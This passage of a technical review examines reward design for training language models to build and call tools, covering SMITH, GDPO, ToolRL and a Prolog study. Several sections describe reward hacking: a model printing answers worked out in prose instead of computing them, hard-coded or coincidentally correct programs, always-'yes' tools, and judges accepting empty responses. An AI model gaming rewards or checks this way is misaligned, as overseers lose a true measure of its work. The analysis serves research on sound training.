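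Tam and colleagues trained a version of SMITH with a weak caller, LFM2.5, whose answers determined the reward. When LFM2.5 called the resulting tools, it got 39.1% right on the 13 training tasks and 30.2% on the ten unfamiliar ones. With tools from the ordinary SMITH writer, it got 38.9% and 42.9%. Training with the weak caller therefore barely improved LFM2.5's accuracy on familiar tasks and lowered it by nearly 13 points on unfamiliar ones. The 38.9% is uncertain, because the paper's text gives 21.1% for what seems to be the same result. The experiment also doesn't show whether the writer adapted too closely to one weak caller or received a noisier reward.

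### Copying the writer into the caller

SMITH's usual caller starts as a copy of the untrained model. Every five updates, the training program replaces the caller's weights with the latest weights of the model being trained. Because that model also practises use tasks, each copy should be a better caller than the last, and the reward should more closely measure what the model can do with its own tools.

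The program could use the live weights instead, but the grading standard would then shift with every update. Tam and colleagues wanted the caller to improve but stay stable for a few updates at a time. In a run of 60 updates, the caller changes 11 times before the final update. In their ablation, a version without these copies did worse than full SMITH on all four test sets.

The same caller normally uses all the tools in a group, so a general improvement in its skill mostly cancels out of the advantages. Changes in the caller then matter mainly when they affect how the tools rank. Learning to chain calls would raise B's reward relative to A's, for example, and learning to pass long lists accurately would do the opposite.

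Zhao and colleagues also let a model's skill in one role determine its reward in another, but with the opposite effect from SMITH, where the same tool earns a higher reward as the caller improves. Their model both invents problems and solves them. The reward for inventing a problem is 1 minus the model's average success rate on it, or 0 if the model always solves it or never does. For example, a problem it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75. As the model gets better at solving, the reward for old problems falls, and it has to invent harder ones.

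The average reward in an early SMITH run fell sharply around the time of the first copy, from 0.662 at step 5, just before the copy, to 0.500 at step 6 and 0.332 at step 7. Tam and colleagues found that the main cause was a rise in tools that failed a basic check, rather than the new caller. The share of tools that failed, mostly because the schema and the function didn't match, had jumped from 2.6% to 23.9%, and each of those tools scored 0 without reaching the caller. Tam and colleagues trace the mismatches to the way the run combined its rewards.

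Tools that reached the caller answered an average of 5.26 out of 8 questions at step 6, down from 5.44 at step 5. If they had still averaged 5.44, the overall average would have been about 0.52 instead of 0.50, so the failed checks account for roughly nine-tenths of the drop in that average.

Step 7 is harder to explain in this way. The failure rate rose only to 28.6%, so the remaining tools must have averaged about 0.46, or 3.7 questions out of 8. Either the tools that passed the check had become worse, or the caller had, or the questions were harder, but the published figures don't show which. Tam and colleagues expect a brief dip after each copy, because skill at using tools lags behind skill at building them early in training, and they recommend checking the caller's performance whenever its weights change.

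### Rewarding the caller

In a use task, the model sees a question and the schemas of up to three stored tools, of which one is meant for that kind of question. It has up to five turns to reach an answer. The reward is

$$r^{\text{correct}} = 2c \cdot \eta(\rho)$$

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ρ is the fraction of the five turns that the model used. The multiplier η is the turn discount. With the settings Tam and colleagues report, it is

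$$\eta(\rho) = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.6\rho & \text{if } \rho \le 0.5 \\ \max\left(0.3,\; 0.7\,(1 - 2(\rho - 0.5))^2\right) & \text{if } \rho > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

For a correct answer, this gives:

| Turns used | ρ | Discount | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.448 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.60 |

Without the minimum of 0.3, a correct answer on the fifth turn would earn nothing, the same as a wrong one. Tam and colleagues state that the minimum takes effect at about 0.83 of the turn budget, "after 5 turns", but in the printed formula it takes effect at about 0.67, and five turns are the whole budget. The formula gives a correct answer 0.60 after either four or five turns, so the model has no incentive to avoid using the fifth turn.

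The discount matters most when the model can already answer a question reliably. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct, seven of them in one turn and one in two. Without a discount, every advantage would be 0, but with it the slower rollout gets −2.65, the same as a single wrong answer would get alongside seven correct ones. The model therefore keeps learning to answer in fewer turns after it has learned to answer correctly.

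*MATCH* (2026) mentions a similar penalty for inefficient calling in OTC-PO, another system that trains models to use tools. SMITH's answers averaged 100 output tokens per question, compared with 174 for the untrained model using LATM. But the ablation has no version without the discount, so the discount's contribution is unknown.

The discount applies only to use tasks. In a build task, a correct answer counts the same toward the reward for B's writer whether the caller made one call to B or chained three.

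### Checking the answers

In build tasks, SMITH's answer checker uses a language model only when the caller's answer doesn't exactly match the known one. Tam and colleagues describe the same arrangement for use tasks in one part of the paper, but elsewhere they describe the use reward as rule-based matching. They don't mention removing the model that compares answers in the ablation without an "LLM judge", so that version may still use a language model to judge answers.

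The two kinds of checker tend to make opposite mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. With the language model's error rates, a tool that always led to wrong answers would score about 0.34 and a perfect tool about 0.84, so the difference between them would be half what an error-free checker would give.

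SMITH's checker may well be more accurate than that. Exact matching is enough to grade most answers about greatest common divisors, which are whole numbers, and a language model can easily distinguish 600 from 300. Mistakes are more likely with polynomial equations, where an answer can be a list of rounded decimals. The checker uses the language model only after an exact match fails. This allows it to accept correct answers in an unexpected format, but it also means that every wrong answer goes to the language model, which might accept it.

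If the checker accepts wrong answers from all tools equally often, the group average cancels most of the error. A mistake that some tools can trigger more than others is more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model judged solutions to mathematics problems during training. In 5 of 10 runs the model's performance collapsed, and in most of those it had learned to submit empty responses, which the judge accepted. That experiment didn't involve tools, but a checker with the same fault could give tool C a high reward whenever the caller submitted the empty string that tool C returned.

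## How a correct answer can come from a poor tool

Even an answer checker that never makes a mistake sees only the final answer, so an answer reward is the same however the model got there. Suppose a model has to write a program that finds the greatest common divisor of 1,200, 1,800 and 2,700. It can earn the full reward without a general method in at least three ways:

- *Printing*: it works out 300 in prose, then writes a program that only prints 300.
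- *Hard-coding*: it stores 300 beside those three numbers in an `if` statement, along with the answers to other questions it has seen.
- *Coincidence*: it writes a program that ignores the middle number. The result is still 300, because that is also the greatest common divisor of 1,200 and 2,700.

Whether these tricks work depends mostly on how many questions the program has to answer and whether its writer could see them.

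### Programs that are right by coincidence

Researchers in semantic parsing had trouble with programs that were right by coincidence well before language models wrote tools. In semantic parsing, a model turns a sentence into a program that carries out the sentence's meaning, and the training data often contains the right result but no program. A *spurious program* produces the right result but doesn't match the sentence's meaning.

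Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, illustrate this with a medal table, which begins:

| Rank | Nation | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | USA | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | GBR | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | CHN | 8 | 11 |

The question is which nation in a medal table won the most silver medals. A program that picks the row with the most silvers returns the USA, but so do programs that pick the row with the most golds or the best rank. All three earn a reward of 1. If the next table had China ahead on silvers and the USA ahead on golds and rank, only the first program would still be right.

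Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) found in *From Language to Programs* that spurious programs can far outnumber correct ones. One of their tasks was to follow instructions for moving people around, such as sending the man in the yellow hat to the left of the woman in blue. The model learned only from the arrangements before and after. On average, at least 1,600 programs per example produced the right arrangement, and almost none matched what the instructions meant. One spurious program moved whoever wore a red shirt to position 1. Rewarding it would teach the model that "man in the yellow hat" refers to someone in a red shirt.

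Spurious programs are often shorter than correct ones, which makes an untrained model more likely to produce them. In one illustration, the spurious program starts out 100 times as likely as the correct one. Both earn the same reward, but about 99% of the update goes toward making the spurious program even more likely. GRPO has the same weakness, since it learns only from the programs that the model samples.

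Guu and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they made the search for programs partly random, so that it sometimes explored continuations to which the model assigned low probability. On the task of moving people, this raised accuracy after five instructions from 20.1% to 33.5%. Searching four times as widely without the randomness gave 13.9%. Second, they gave every rewarded program equal weight in the update, regardless of the probability the model assigned it. This raised accuracy further, to 42.4%, but on a task with simpler programs it lowered accuracy from 34.3% to 23.5%.

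Both remedies make training more likely to include the correct program among those it reinforces, but neither identifies which one is correct. Agarwal and colleagues tried to identify it with an additional reward, given only to programs that produce the right answer. The reward depends on features such as the program's length and how the items it mentions relate to the question. Training adjusts the weight of each feature so that a model trained with the reward does better on separate validation questions. Together with a broader search for programs, this improved on earlier results by 1.2% and 2.4% on two benchmarks of questions about tables.

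A simpler defence is to test the same program on several questions. Agarwal and colleagues note that coincidence is less of a problem when each program has to fit several input-output pairs. A rule that is right half the time by luck would get all 16 of SMITH's grading questions right only once in 65,536 attempts. But SMITH rewards the share of correct answers, so that rule would still earn a reward of about 0.5.

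Coincidentally correct answers can also be more common than they seem. Tool B accepts only two numbers, so a caller might pass it the first two numbers of a longer list. The answer is then wrong only if those two share a factor that the rest of the list lacks, which happens for about 27% of random three-number lists and 34% of random four-number lists. If the 16 questions were split evenly between the two lengths, B would get about 11 right, compared with 4 in the invented results used earlier. Its advantage would then be +0.75 instead of −0.09, and training would reinforce a tool that fails on almost a third of the questions.

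### Working in prose, printing in Prolog

*Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of printing. A Prolog program states facts and rules, and the Prolog system computes what follows from them. The researchers wanted a record of reasoning that people could audit, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

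They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 1,750 grade-school word problems. For each problem, the model wrote its reasoning in prose and then a Prolog program, whose output counted as the answer. They compared four prompts:

- *SP-Base* has a minimal template, in which the program sets `X` to the "final numeric answer".
- *SP-Struct* requires numbered steps in the prose, and code that defines any intermediate values it needs.
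- *SP-Declare* requires a named fact for every number in the problem and forbids bare numbers in the final calculation.
- *SP-Reflect* adds to SP-Struct a review of the reasoning before the model writes any code.

The experiments combined each prompt with three sets of rewards, called suites. Suite 1 gives 2 points for the right answer, 1 for a wrong number and 0.5 for code that only executes. Prolog syntax and following the response format can earn up to 2.5 more. A wrong number with full marks for syntax and format can therefore earn 3.5 points, compared with 4.5 for the right one. Suite 2 also rewards similarity to a reference program. Suite 3 adds a reward for structure, which grows with the number of helper facts or rules and arithmetic constraints. This reward is cut to a fifth if the final clause simply assigns a number. Suite 3 also shifts weight toward correct answers as training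 goes on.

All three suites include rewards for syntax and format, so the study never tests an answer reward alone. Suite 1 comes closest. One of the problems asks how many more cakes Louise must bake to reach 60. A model trained with SP-Struct and suite 1 worked through seven steps in prose, reached 10 and wrote this program:

```prolog
:- use_module(library(clpq)).

solve(C) :-
    C = 10.
```

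With the same prompt and suite, the best run answered 89.87% of the 375 validation problems correctly, but only 1.60% of its programs passed a structural test, which requires at least one fact or rule besides `solve` and at least one arithmetic constraint.

Some of the other 98.4% of programs still did arithmetic in Prolog. One found how many of Michael's 36 pets are bunnies with the single constraint `X = 36 - (0.25 * 36 + 0.50 * 36)`, but it failed the test because it had no helper fact or rule. From reading the logs, Mellgren and colleagues conclude that the model did its intermediate reasoning in prose and left only the final computation to Prolog. They don't count how many programs contained no calculation at all.

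The test can also pass a program with a serious fault. One SP-Declare program correctly calculates how much of Walter's weekly pay goes to his schooling, starting from facts such as `working_days(Walter, 5)`. In Prolog, a capitalised name is a variable, so this fact means that everyone works five days. The answer is right only because Walter is the only worker in the problem.

Mellgren and colleagues call the model's reliance on prose a form of reward hacking, citing MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose work on production training links reward hacking to broader misbehaviour. The label suits the cake program better than programs written under SP-Base, because SP-Struct told the model to use constraints, though the reward didn't enforce this, while SP-Base practically told it to insert the final number.

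### Does auditable code cost accuracy?

Mellgren and colleagues conclude that accuracy trades off against auditability. Their results support a weaker claim, because the accuracy lost to structure varies widely with the prompt and the number of tries. The table compares suite 1 with suite 3, and all figures are percentages. With multiple tries, the model writes up to 20 programs and stops at the first that returns a number.

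| Prompt | Tries | Accuracy, suite 1 → 3 | Structure, suite 1 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP-Base | Single | 77.87 → 82.67 | 0.00 → 0.27 |
| SP-Base | Multiple | 85.33 → 82.93 | 0.27 → 0.00 |
| SP-Struct | Single | 85.33 → 64.27 | 1.07 → 66.93 |
| SP-Struct | Multiple | 89.87 → 83.73 | 1.60 → 89.60 |
| SP-Declare | Single | 34.40 → 26.27 | 49.60 → 42.40 |
| SP-Declare | Multiple | 66.93 → 62.40 | 94.67 → 90.40 |
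| SP-Reflect | Single | 74.40 → 72.00 | 0.80 → 76.27 |
| SP-Reflect | Multiple | 88.53 → 87.73 | 1.33 → 91.47 |

With SP-Struct and a single try, suite 3 lowers accuracy by 21 points, or 79 of 375 problems. With SP-Reflect and multiple tries, it raises structure by 90 points and lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, a difference of only three problems that could easily be chance. Even with a single try, accuracy under SP-Reflect falls by just 2.4 points.

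More elaborate programs fail more often, but allowing several attempts reduces this disadvantage because a failed program leads to another attempt. Retrying only requires checking that the program outputs a number, not knowing the correct answer, so a person using the model could do it too. It doesn't help when a program runs but returns the wrong number.

The prompt sometimes matters more than the reward. With the SP-Declare prompt and suite 1, which doesn't reward structure, 94.67% of programs passed the structure test, but accuracy was only 66.93%. With the SP-Base prompt, the structure reward had almost no effect, perhaps because the prompt's template contains the kind of program that suite 3 penalises.

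The trade-off is less regular than the paper's text suggests. The text credits suite 3 with raising SP-Declare's structure from 49.60% to 94.67%, but both figures come from suite 1, one with a single try and the other with multiple tries. Suite 1 gives the highest accuracy in five of the eight combinations of prompt and number of tries, suite 2 in two and suite 3 in one, although the text states that suite 1 is consistently the highest.

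The results of supervised fine-tuning on the reference programs are another reason to doubt a fixed trade-off between accuracy and structure. With SP-Struct and a single try, the fine-tuned model scored 21.60% on accuracy and 64.27% on structure. GRPO with suite 3 scored higher on both, at 64.27% and 66.93%. Mellgren and colleagues report no structure score for the untrained model, so it isn't clear whether training with suite 1 reduced how much of its reasoning the model put into Prolog or just didn't increase it.

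Letting the model run its code while answering didn't change much. With suite 1 and SP-Struct, the two versions of this setup reached 84.27% and 86.13% accuracy, but at most 5.87% of the programs passed the structure test. When a program failed, the model received automatic feedback with instructions to reflect and recalculate, followed by a template containing `X = final_number`. A model that followed the template literally would do the calculation in prose and print the result.

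The method also worked on problems outside the validation set. After training on all 7,473 problems in the dataset, the model answered 80.21% of the official test set correctly with multiple tries. Mellgren and colleagues then tested it on multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. It scored 58.13% on MMLU-STEM and 30.67% on MMLU-Pro, close to some models with 7 billion parameters. But the prompt told the model to choose an option in prose and then write a program that sets `X` to the option's number. As the researchers acknowledge, this mainly tests whether the model can write well-formed Prolog for an option number. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the model can reason in Prolog about unfamiliar subjects.

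### What SMITH's safeguards leave open

Each Prolog program in that study answers one question, and `solve` takes no information about the problem as input, so a program can give the correct answer just by printing 10. A stored tool that always returned 10 would fail on the next question about cakes. SMITH's writer can't print the answers to the grading questions because it never sees those questions.

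The caller does see them and might solve them in prose. SMITH's tool-call rule is meant to exclude such answers. It requires the final answer to be "produced via a successful tool call", but Tam and colleagues don't explain how the training program connects the answer to the call. If the program checks only that some call succeeded, the caller could call the empty tool C, ignore the result and work out the answer itself, and C's writer would still earn credit. This could plausibly happen with greatest common divisors, since the same base model did well on them in KTCE even with an empty tool.

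A stricter program could require the tool's output to match the final answer. That would exclude C, but it would also exclude some useful tools, such as a function that computes a ratio and leaves the last multiplication to the caller. And it would accept this one:

```python
def verify_gcd(candidate):
    return candidate
```

If the schema describes `candidate` as the greatest common divisor that the caller has found, the caller computes the answer and the tool only returns it. One of SMITH's conflicting requirements, that the function take the whole question as its only parameter, makes such a tool harder to write. Harder grading questions also help, but only on tasks the caller can't do without a tool. For example, a caller that can find the greatest common divisor of four numbers in prose may not be able to solve an equation of degree 5.

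SMITH's tools can't all be of this kind. They sharply raised the average accuracy of LFM2.5, the small caller, on unfamiliar tasks, and a tool that repeats its input wouldn't help a caller that doesn't know the answer. Some tools could still do nothing on easier tasks without this being visible in the average. Comparing the caller's accuracy with and without each tool would identify them, but would require more conversations during training.

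The writer can still learn answers that recur across prompts, even when the questions are hidden. In a separate test of TroVE, Tam and colleagues found that the 210 logged Tower of Hanoi questions had 3 distinct wordings, and the same three-disk question appeared 70 times. The 210 logged cryptarithms, puzzles in which letters stand for digits, included 10 distinct questions. If SMITH's training questions repeat in the same way, the 16 Tower of Hanoi questions that grade a tool may all be the same five-disk question. A writer could eventually learn to include that one answer in its tools, and neither the hidden questions nor the jump in difficulty would catch it.

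Some tasks also have so few possible answers that a tool that always gives the same one can score well. One of the 13 training tasks is to decide whether two strings are isomorphic, meaning that replacing each letter of one consistently gives the other. The answer is yes or no, however long the strings are. If the two answers are equally common, a tool that always returns yes scores about 0.5. SMITH would almost certainly store it, because a tool needs only one correct answer out of 16 to enter the collection used for training the caller. Once the collection holds 20 tools for a task, each new tool replaces the lowest-scoring one, so the always-yes tool would eventually be removed if the writer learned to produce better ones.

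## Combining the rewards

Under SMITH's tool-call rule, a tool with any correct answers must have run. A flat bonus for running therefore changes the ranking only among tools with no correct answers. In the greatest-common-divisor example, these are tool C, which is empty, and tool D, which crashes.

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

$$r = r^{\text{answer}} + w \cdot r^{\text{run}}$$

The table uses *w* = 0.5 and assumes that the run check gives each tool arguments it accepts.

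| Tool | Answer reward | Sum | Advantage, answers only | Advantage, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, any length of list | 0.875 | 1.375 | +1.66 | +1.45 |
| B, two numbers only | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.09 | +0.19 |
| C, empty string | 0 | 0.5 | −0.79 | −0.32 |
| D, crashes | 0 | 0 | −0.79 | −1.33 |

The sum separates C from D, which gives a weak writer something to learn from when none of its tools produces a right answer. But the bonus also raises B's reward by 0.5 and the group's average by only 0.375, because D doesn't receive it. This makes B's advantage positive, so training now reinforces a tool that accepts only two numbers.

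A smaller bonus avoids this. In this group, B's advantage is positive only if *w* is above 0.125. With *w* = 0.1, the advantages are +1.63, −0.02, −0.68 and −0.94, so C and D remain distinct and training no longer favours B. But the threshold depends on the other tools in the group. When no tool earns a correct answer, even a tiny bonus acts like a run reward, as in text-to-SQL.

### Gates

A gate pays one reward only if another is high enough. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use one to stop a model from chasing an easy reward at the expense of a harder one. In symbols, the gated reward is

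$$r^{\text{gated}} = r^{\text{extra}} \times \mathbf{1}\left[\, r^{\text{main}} \ge t \,\right]$$

where *t* is a threshold, and the bracketed term is 1 if the main reward reaches it and 0 if not. Paying for answers only if the code runs would change nothing in SMITH, since the tool-call rule already requires it. Paying for running only if the tool earns at least one correct answer would be worse than a plain sum. C and D would tie again at −0.92, while B's advantage would rise to +0.38.

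Gates are more useful when the extra reward measures something that a correct answer doesn't imply, such as brevity. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model quickly learned to be brief and lost accuracy as a result. Reducing the weight on brevity to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit.

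Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. With ordinary GRPO, this condition raised accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of responses over the length limit also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2%. Before training, the model's accuracy was 55.4% and 85.6% of its responses were over the limit, so the condition recovered some of the lost accuracy and kept much of the reduction in length.

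### Schedules

A schedule changes the weights as training proceeds. For example, the bonus for running could start at 0.5 and fall steadily to zero over *S* updates:

$$w(s) = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{s}{S}\right)$$

This gives the most credit for running at the start, when few tools produce correct answers. But in a 60-update run, the weight would not fall below 0.125 until after update 45. Groups like the one above would reinforce B until then, leaving only a quarter of the run to reverse the effect. It would be simpler to apply the bonus only in groups where no tool produces a correct answer. This would still favour empty tools over crashing ones in those groups, but B's advantage in the group above would be negative.

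*Tool Zero* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains models to call existing tools, using a reward schedule that encourages exploration early in training and then shifts toward precision on the final task. Zeng and colleagues report a gain of more than 7% over both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that starts from a fine-tuned model. Because their models start without any fine-tuning, the gain doesn't isolate the schedule's effect.

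A more direct test of a different schedule gave poor results. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained models with a format reward of 0 or 1 plus a correctness reward between −3 and 3, which compares the model's tool calls with known correct ones. They then added a reward for longer reasoning, with either a fixed target length or one that doubled over training. The scores are overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for calling tools:

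| Model | No length reward | Fixed target | Rising target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.20% | 33.23% | 28.51% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.98% | 48.89% | 48.24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.10% | 44.98% | 43.15% |

The rising target did worse than the fixed one for all three models. The problem may be rewarding length at all, since Qian and colleagues also report that gradually changing the scale of the rewards helps models progress from simple to complex behaviour.

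### Normalising each reward separately

When the rewards are summed, GRPO computes advantages from the total alone. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two rollouts and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If one rollout earns neither reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between the two cases.

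Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), calculates an advantage for each reward before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

It then rescales these totals across the whole batch. In the example, earning both rewards now doubles the better rollout's advantage before rescaling.

GDPO doesn't preserve every distinction. In another example from Liu and colleagues, three rollouts earn 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. The two sets of normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel, and every advantage is zero under GDPO as well as GRPO, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO produces non-zero advantages here.

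GDPO produced modest but consistent gains on tool calling. In the same training setup as *ToolRL*, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 30.18% to 32.81% and its share of correctly formatted responses from 76.33% to 80.66%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 39.20% to 40.87%. These figures are averages over five runs. When the only change was to drop the division by the standard deviation, the smaller model never learned the format.

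When training a model to write tools, the main benefit of GDPO is that a reward with a small weight keeps a small influence. Suppose that none of the four tools in a group gets a right answer, but three run and one crashes. With a bonus of 0.1 for running, summing the rewards before normalizing gives advantages of +0.58 for the tools that run and −1.73 for the one that crashes. GDPO with a weight of 0.1 gives +0.06 and −0.17 before rescaling, so other groups in the batch, where the answers do differ, would have far more influence on the update.

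GDPO doesn't solve the problem with tool B. With a weight of 0.5 on running, the four tools get +1.95, +0.20, −0.50 and −1.65 before rescaling, which is much the same pattern as the sum produces.

Normalising each reward separately can also make rare failures more important. *Decomposer* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a model that turns music into programs, notes that rewards with high variance can dominate a weighted sum. A run reward varies little when crashes are rare, so it has little influence on the sum. Separate normalisation removes this difference in scale. If one of eight tools crashes, its run reward contributes −2.65 times the weight given to that reward. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) also uses GDPO, to train a model that answers questions by searching.

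The range of calls over which scores are normalised also affects what the model learns. In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) check the final answer and also score each tool call with a learned reward model. When they normalised the call scores across the whole group of attempts, the model being trained learned to make fewer calls rather than better ones. They therefore compare each call only with calls made on the same turn of other attempts. This method still relies on a judge, because the reward model grades the calls.

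### Fewer errors, few extra correct programs

Liu and colleagues also tested something close to adding a run reward to an answer reward. They trained a model to solve programming problems, rewarding it for the share of tests passed and for responses that were both short and fully correct. A second version added a reward of 1 for code that ran without an error. In the table, each arrow shows the change from the first version to the second, and all figures are percentages.

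| Test set | Tests passed, GRPO | Programs with errors, GRPO | Tests passed, GDPO | Programs with errors, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2 → 68.1 | 25.0 → 20.3 | 68.3 → 67.8 | 23.5 → 18.8 |
| CodeContests | 63.2 → 65.6 | 14.1 → 3.9 | 65.8 → 65.6 | 13.2 → 2.5 |
| Codeforces | 68.1 → 69.5 | 7.0 → 2.5 | 71.2 → 69.4 | 5.6 → 1.8 |
| Taco | 45.1 → 44.4 | 37.7 → 30.0 | 48.4 → 45.1 | 36.2 → 28.0 |

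The added reward reduced errors in every case, but it raised the share of tests passed in only three of eight comparisons, by at most 2.4 points. With GDPO, the share of tests passed fell on all four test sets. On CodeContests with GRPO, errors fell by about 10 points while the share of tests passed rose by about 2, so much of the code that stopped crashing probably still gave wrong answers. The model may have learned to suppress errors or to write simpler programs, but the figures don't show which.

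These programs each solve a single problem and are not stored as tools, and the smaller differences could be chance. Still, the results suggest that when a model is already rewarded for correct results, adding a reward for clean execution mostly just makes more of its programs run cleanly.

### Precision and completeness

Some pairs of rewards are harder to add because a model can raise one by lowering the other. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments*, where they trained models to call existing tools. Their questions break down into smaller ones, each answerable with a tool. If a model makes *p* calls and solves *q* of the smaller questions, *q*/*p* measures its precision and *q* measures how much of the task it completed.

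They compared four rewards on Qwen2.5-7B. The table applies each formula to an invented question with four parts.

| Behaviour | *q*/*p* | *q* | *q*²/*p* | 2*q*/(*p* + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One successful call, then stop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four calls, four parts solved | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Twelve calls, four parts solved | 0.33 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.62 |

Rewarding precision alone led to unfinished tasks, as expected from the first column, because stopping after one good call earns the full reward. Rewarding completion alone led the model to call tools too often. Ye and colleagues found that the product *q*²/*p* made training unstable, and they attribute this to its discrete values. They found that 2*q*/(*p* + 1) gave the best balance. Training with that formula and GRPO raised the model's combined score for precision and completeness on their own test set from 25.97 to 46.78.

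The preferred formula can still give a higher reward for solving less of a question. On a four-part question, a model that solves every part in twelve calls earns 0.62, less than one that solves a single part and stops. This happens whenever the model needs more than seven calls to solve all four parts. A reward for tool creation that penalised failed calls would carry the same risk, since a writer could avoid failures by building tools for only the easiest questions.

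### SMITH's format reward

SMITH uses a sum for its build tasks, but the added term concerns the schema instead of execution. A tool earns a format reward of 0.5 if the response contains exactly one block of Python and one schema, and their function names and parameters agree. Tam and colleagues add this to the share of held-out questions answered correctly:

$$r^{\text{build}} = r^{\text{format}} + r^{\text{eval}}$$

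A mismatch only forfeits the 0.5, whereas a missing function or schema ends the attempt.

The check catches a fault that the writer can easily fix. A schema that names a function absent from the code makes the tool impossible to call, and the answer reward alone would give that tool the same zero as one with an algorithm that never gives the right answer. But the 0.5 for passing the check equals the reward for eight correct answers out of 16. If a tool for greatest common divisors had an optional parameter that its schema omitted, a caller could still use it, but the tool would need more than eight correct answers to outscore an empty tool whose schema matches its code.

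When every tool in a group has a matching schema, the 0.5 cancels out and only the answers affect the advantages. The version of SMITH without a quality judge appears from its description to use the same format reward, so it doesn't test an answer reward alone.

Tam and colleagues are less clear about how they combine the rewards when they use the judge. They pass the judge's score to DAPO as an "independent reward axis" with its own coefficient, but they don't state whether DAPO normalises it separately, as in GDPO, or adds it to the other rewards before normalising. If DAPO adds it before normalising, the judge's score is no more independent than any other term in a weighted sum.

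### Naming drift

An earlier configuration of SMITH did use a plain sum of three rewards:

$$r^{\text{build}} = r^{\text{format}} + r^{\text{eval}} + 0.5\, r^{\text{judge}}$$

The format reward went up to 1, with half for a matching function name and half for matching parameters. The judge was a fixed 30-billion-parameter model. This is the run whose answer reward fell by half in two steps, mostly because of mismatched schemas at first. Tam and colleagues logged it as follows:

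| Step | Total reward | Answer reward | Wrong function name | Wrong parameters | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.363 | 0.386 | 23.4% | 11.5% | 34.9% |
| 2 | 1.809 | 0.466 | 8.3% | 2.1% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 2.026 | 0.557 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 2.043 | 0.684 | 5.2% | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 2.123 | 0.662 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 1.641 | 0.500 | 13.5% | 10.4% | 23.9% |
| 7 | 1.402 | 0.332 | 14.1% | 14.1% | 28.6% |

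At step 6, the model began writing several functions with plausible names, while the schema referred to a name that none of them had. Tam and colleagues call this *naming drift*. In a separate count from the event logs, 46 of 238 tools (19.3%) failed at step 6, but 20 of those had the wrong parameters, not the wrong name.

Tam and colleagues attribute this to two parts of the reward treating the same fault differently. The structural check gave zero to a tool with a missing function, but the judge's rule only halved the judge's score. A tool the judge scored at 0.4 would still add 0.2 to the total. They describe this as a leak that reinforces broken tools whenever the judge scores them highly enough.

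### Did the judge reinforce broken tools?

This explanation is unlikely because, by the paper's own account, the training program ended an attempt as soon as the structural check failed, before the judge scored anything. A broken tool therefore never received the partial credit that supposedly reinforced it.

Even if it had, the credit would have been too small. Under Tam and colleagues' formula, a broken tool gets a positive advantage only if the judge's score is more than twice the group's average reward. The score can't exceed 1, so the average would have to be below 0.5, or below 0.25 if the score is halved. The logged averages range from 1.363 to 2.123, though individual groups could fall well below that. Since any tool that passed the check earned at least 1 for format, an average below 0.25 would require at least seven broken tools in a group of eight, which is very improbable when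 2.6% of tools fail.

The logged totals don't quite fit the printed formula. At step 5, the recorded average is 2.123, but the formula allows at most 2.02. This discrepancy is much too small to make the explanation work.

The early steps are also evidence against it. Failures fell from 34.9% to 2.1% between steps 1 and 3 under the same rewards, so the rewards could evidently teach the model to match its schemas. Failures then rose to 9.4% at step 4 and fell again. The published data stop at step 7, so we don't know whether the later rise would also have reversed.

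Tam and colleagues offer another explanation that fits better. Between steps 3 and 5, tools with helper functions tended to answer more questions correctly. Training reinforced that style, and the model then began splitting its code into so many functions that it lost track of the one named in the schema. The judge may have contributed, because its instructions favoured well-divided code, but the answer reward would have reinforced the same style without it. The appendix describes corrections to the judge but reports no run that changes only the judge, so its contribution is unknown.

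This matters for training without a quality judge, because removing the judge wouldn't necessarily prevent naming drift. Tam and colleagues draw five lessons from the failure, and some are useful whatever caused it:

- *Make a fatal fault fatal in every reward.* This is sensible if a judge scores broken tools, but in this run it never saw them.
- *Tell the judge what the structural check requires.* This matters only if there is a judge.
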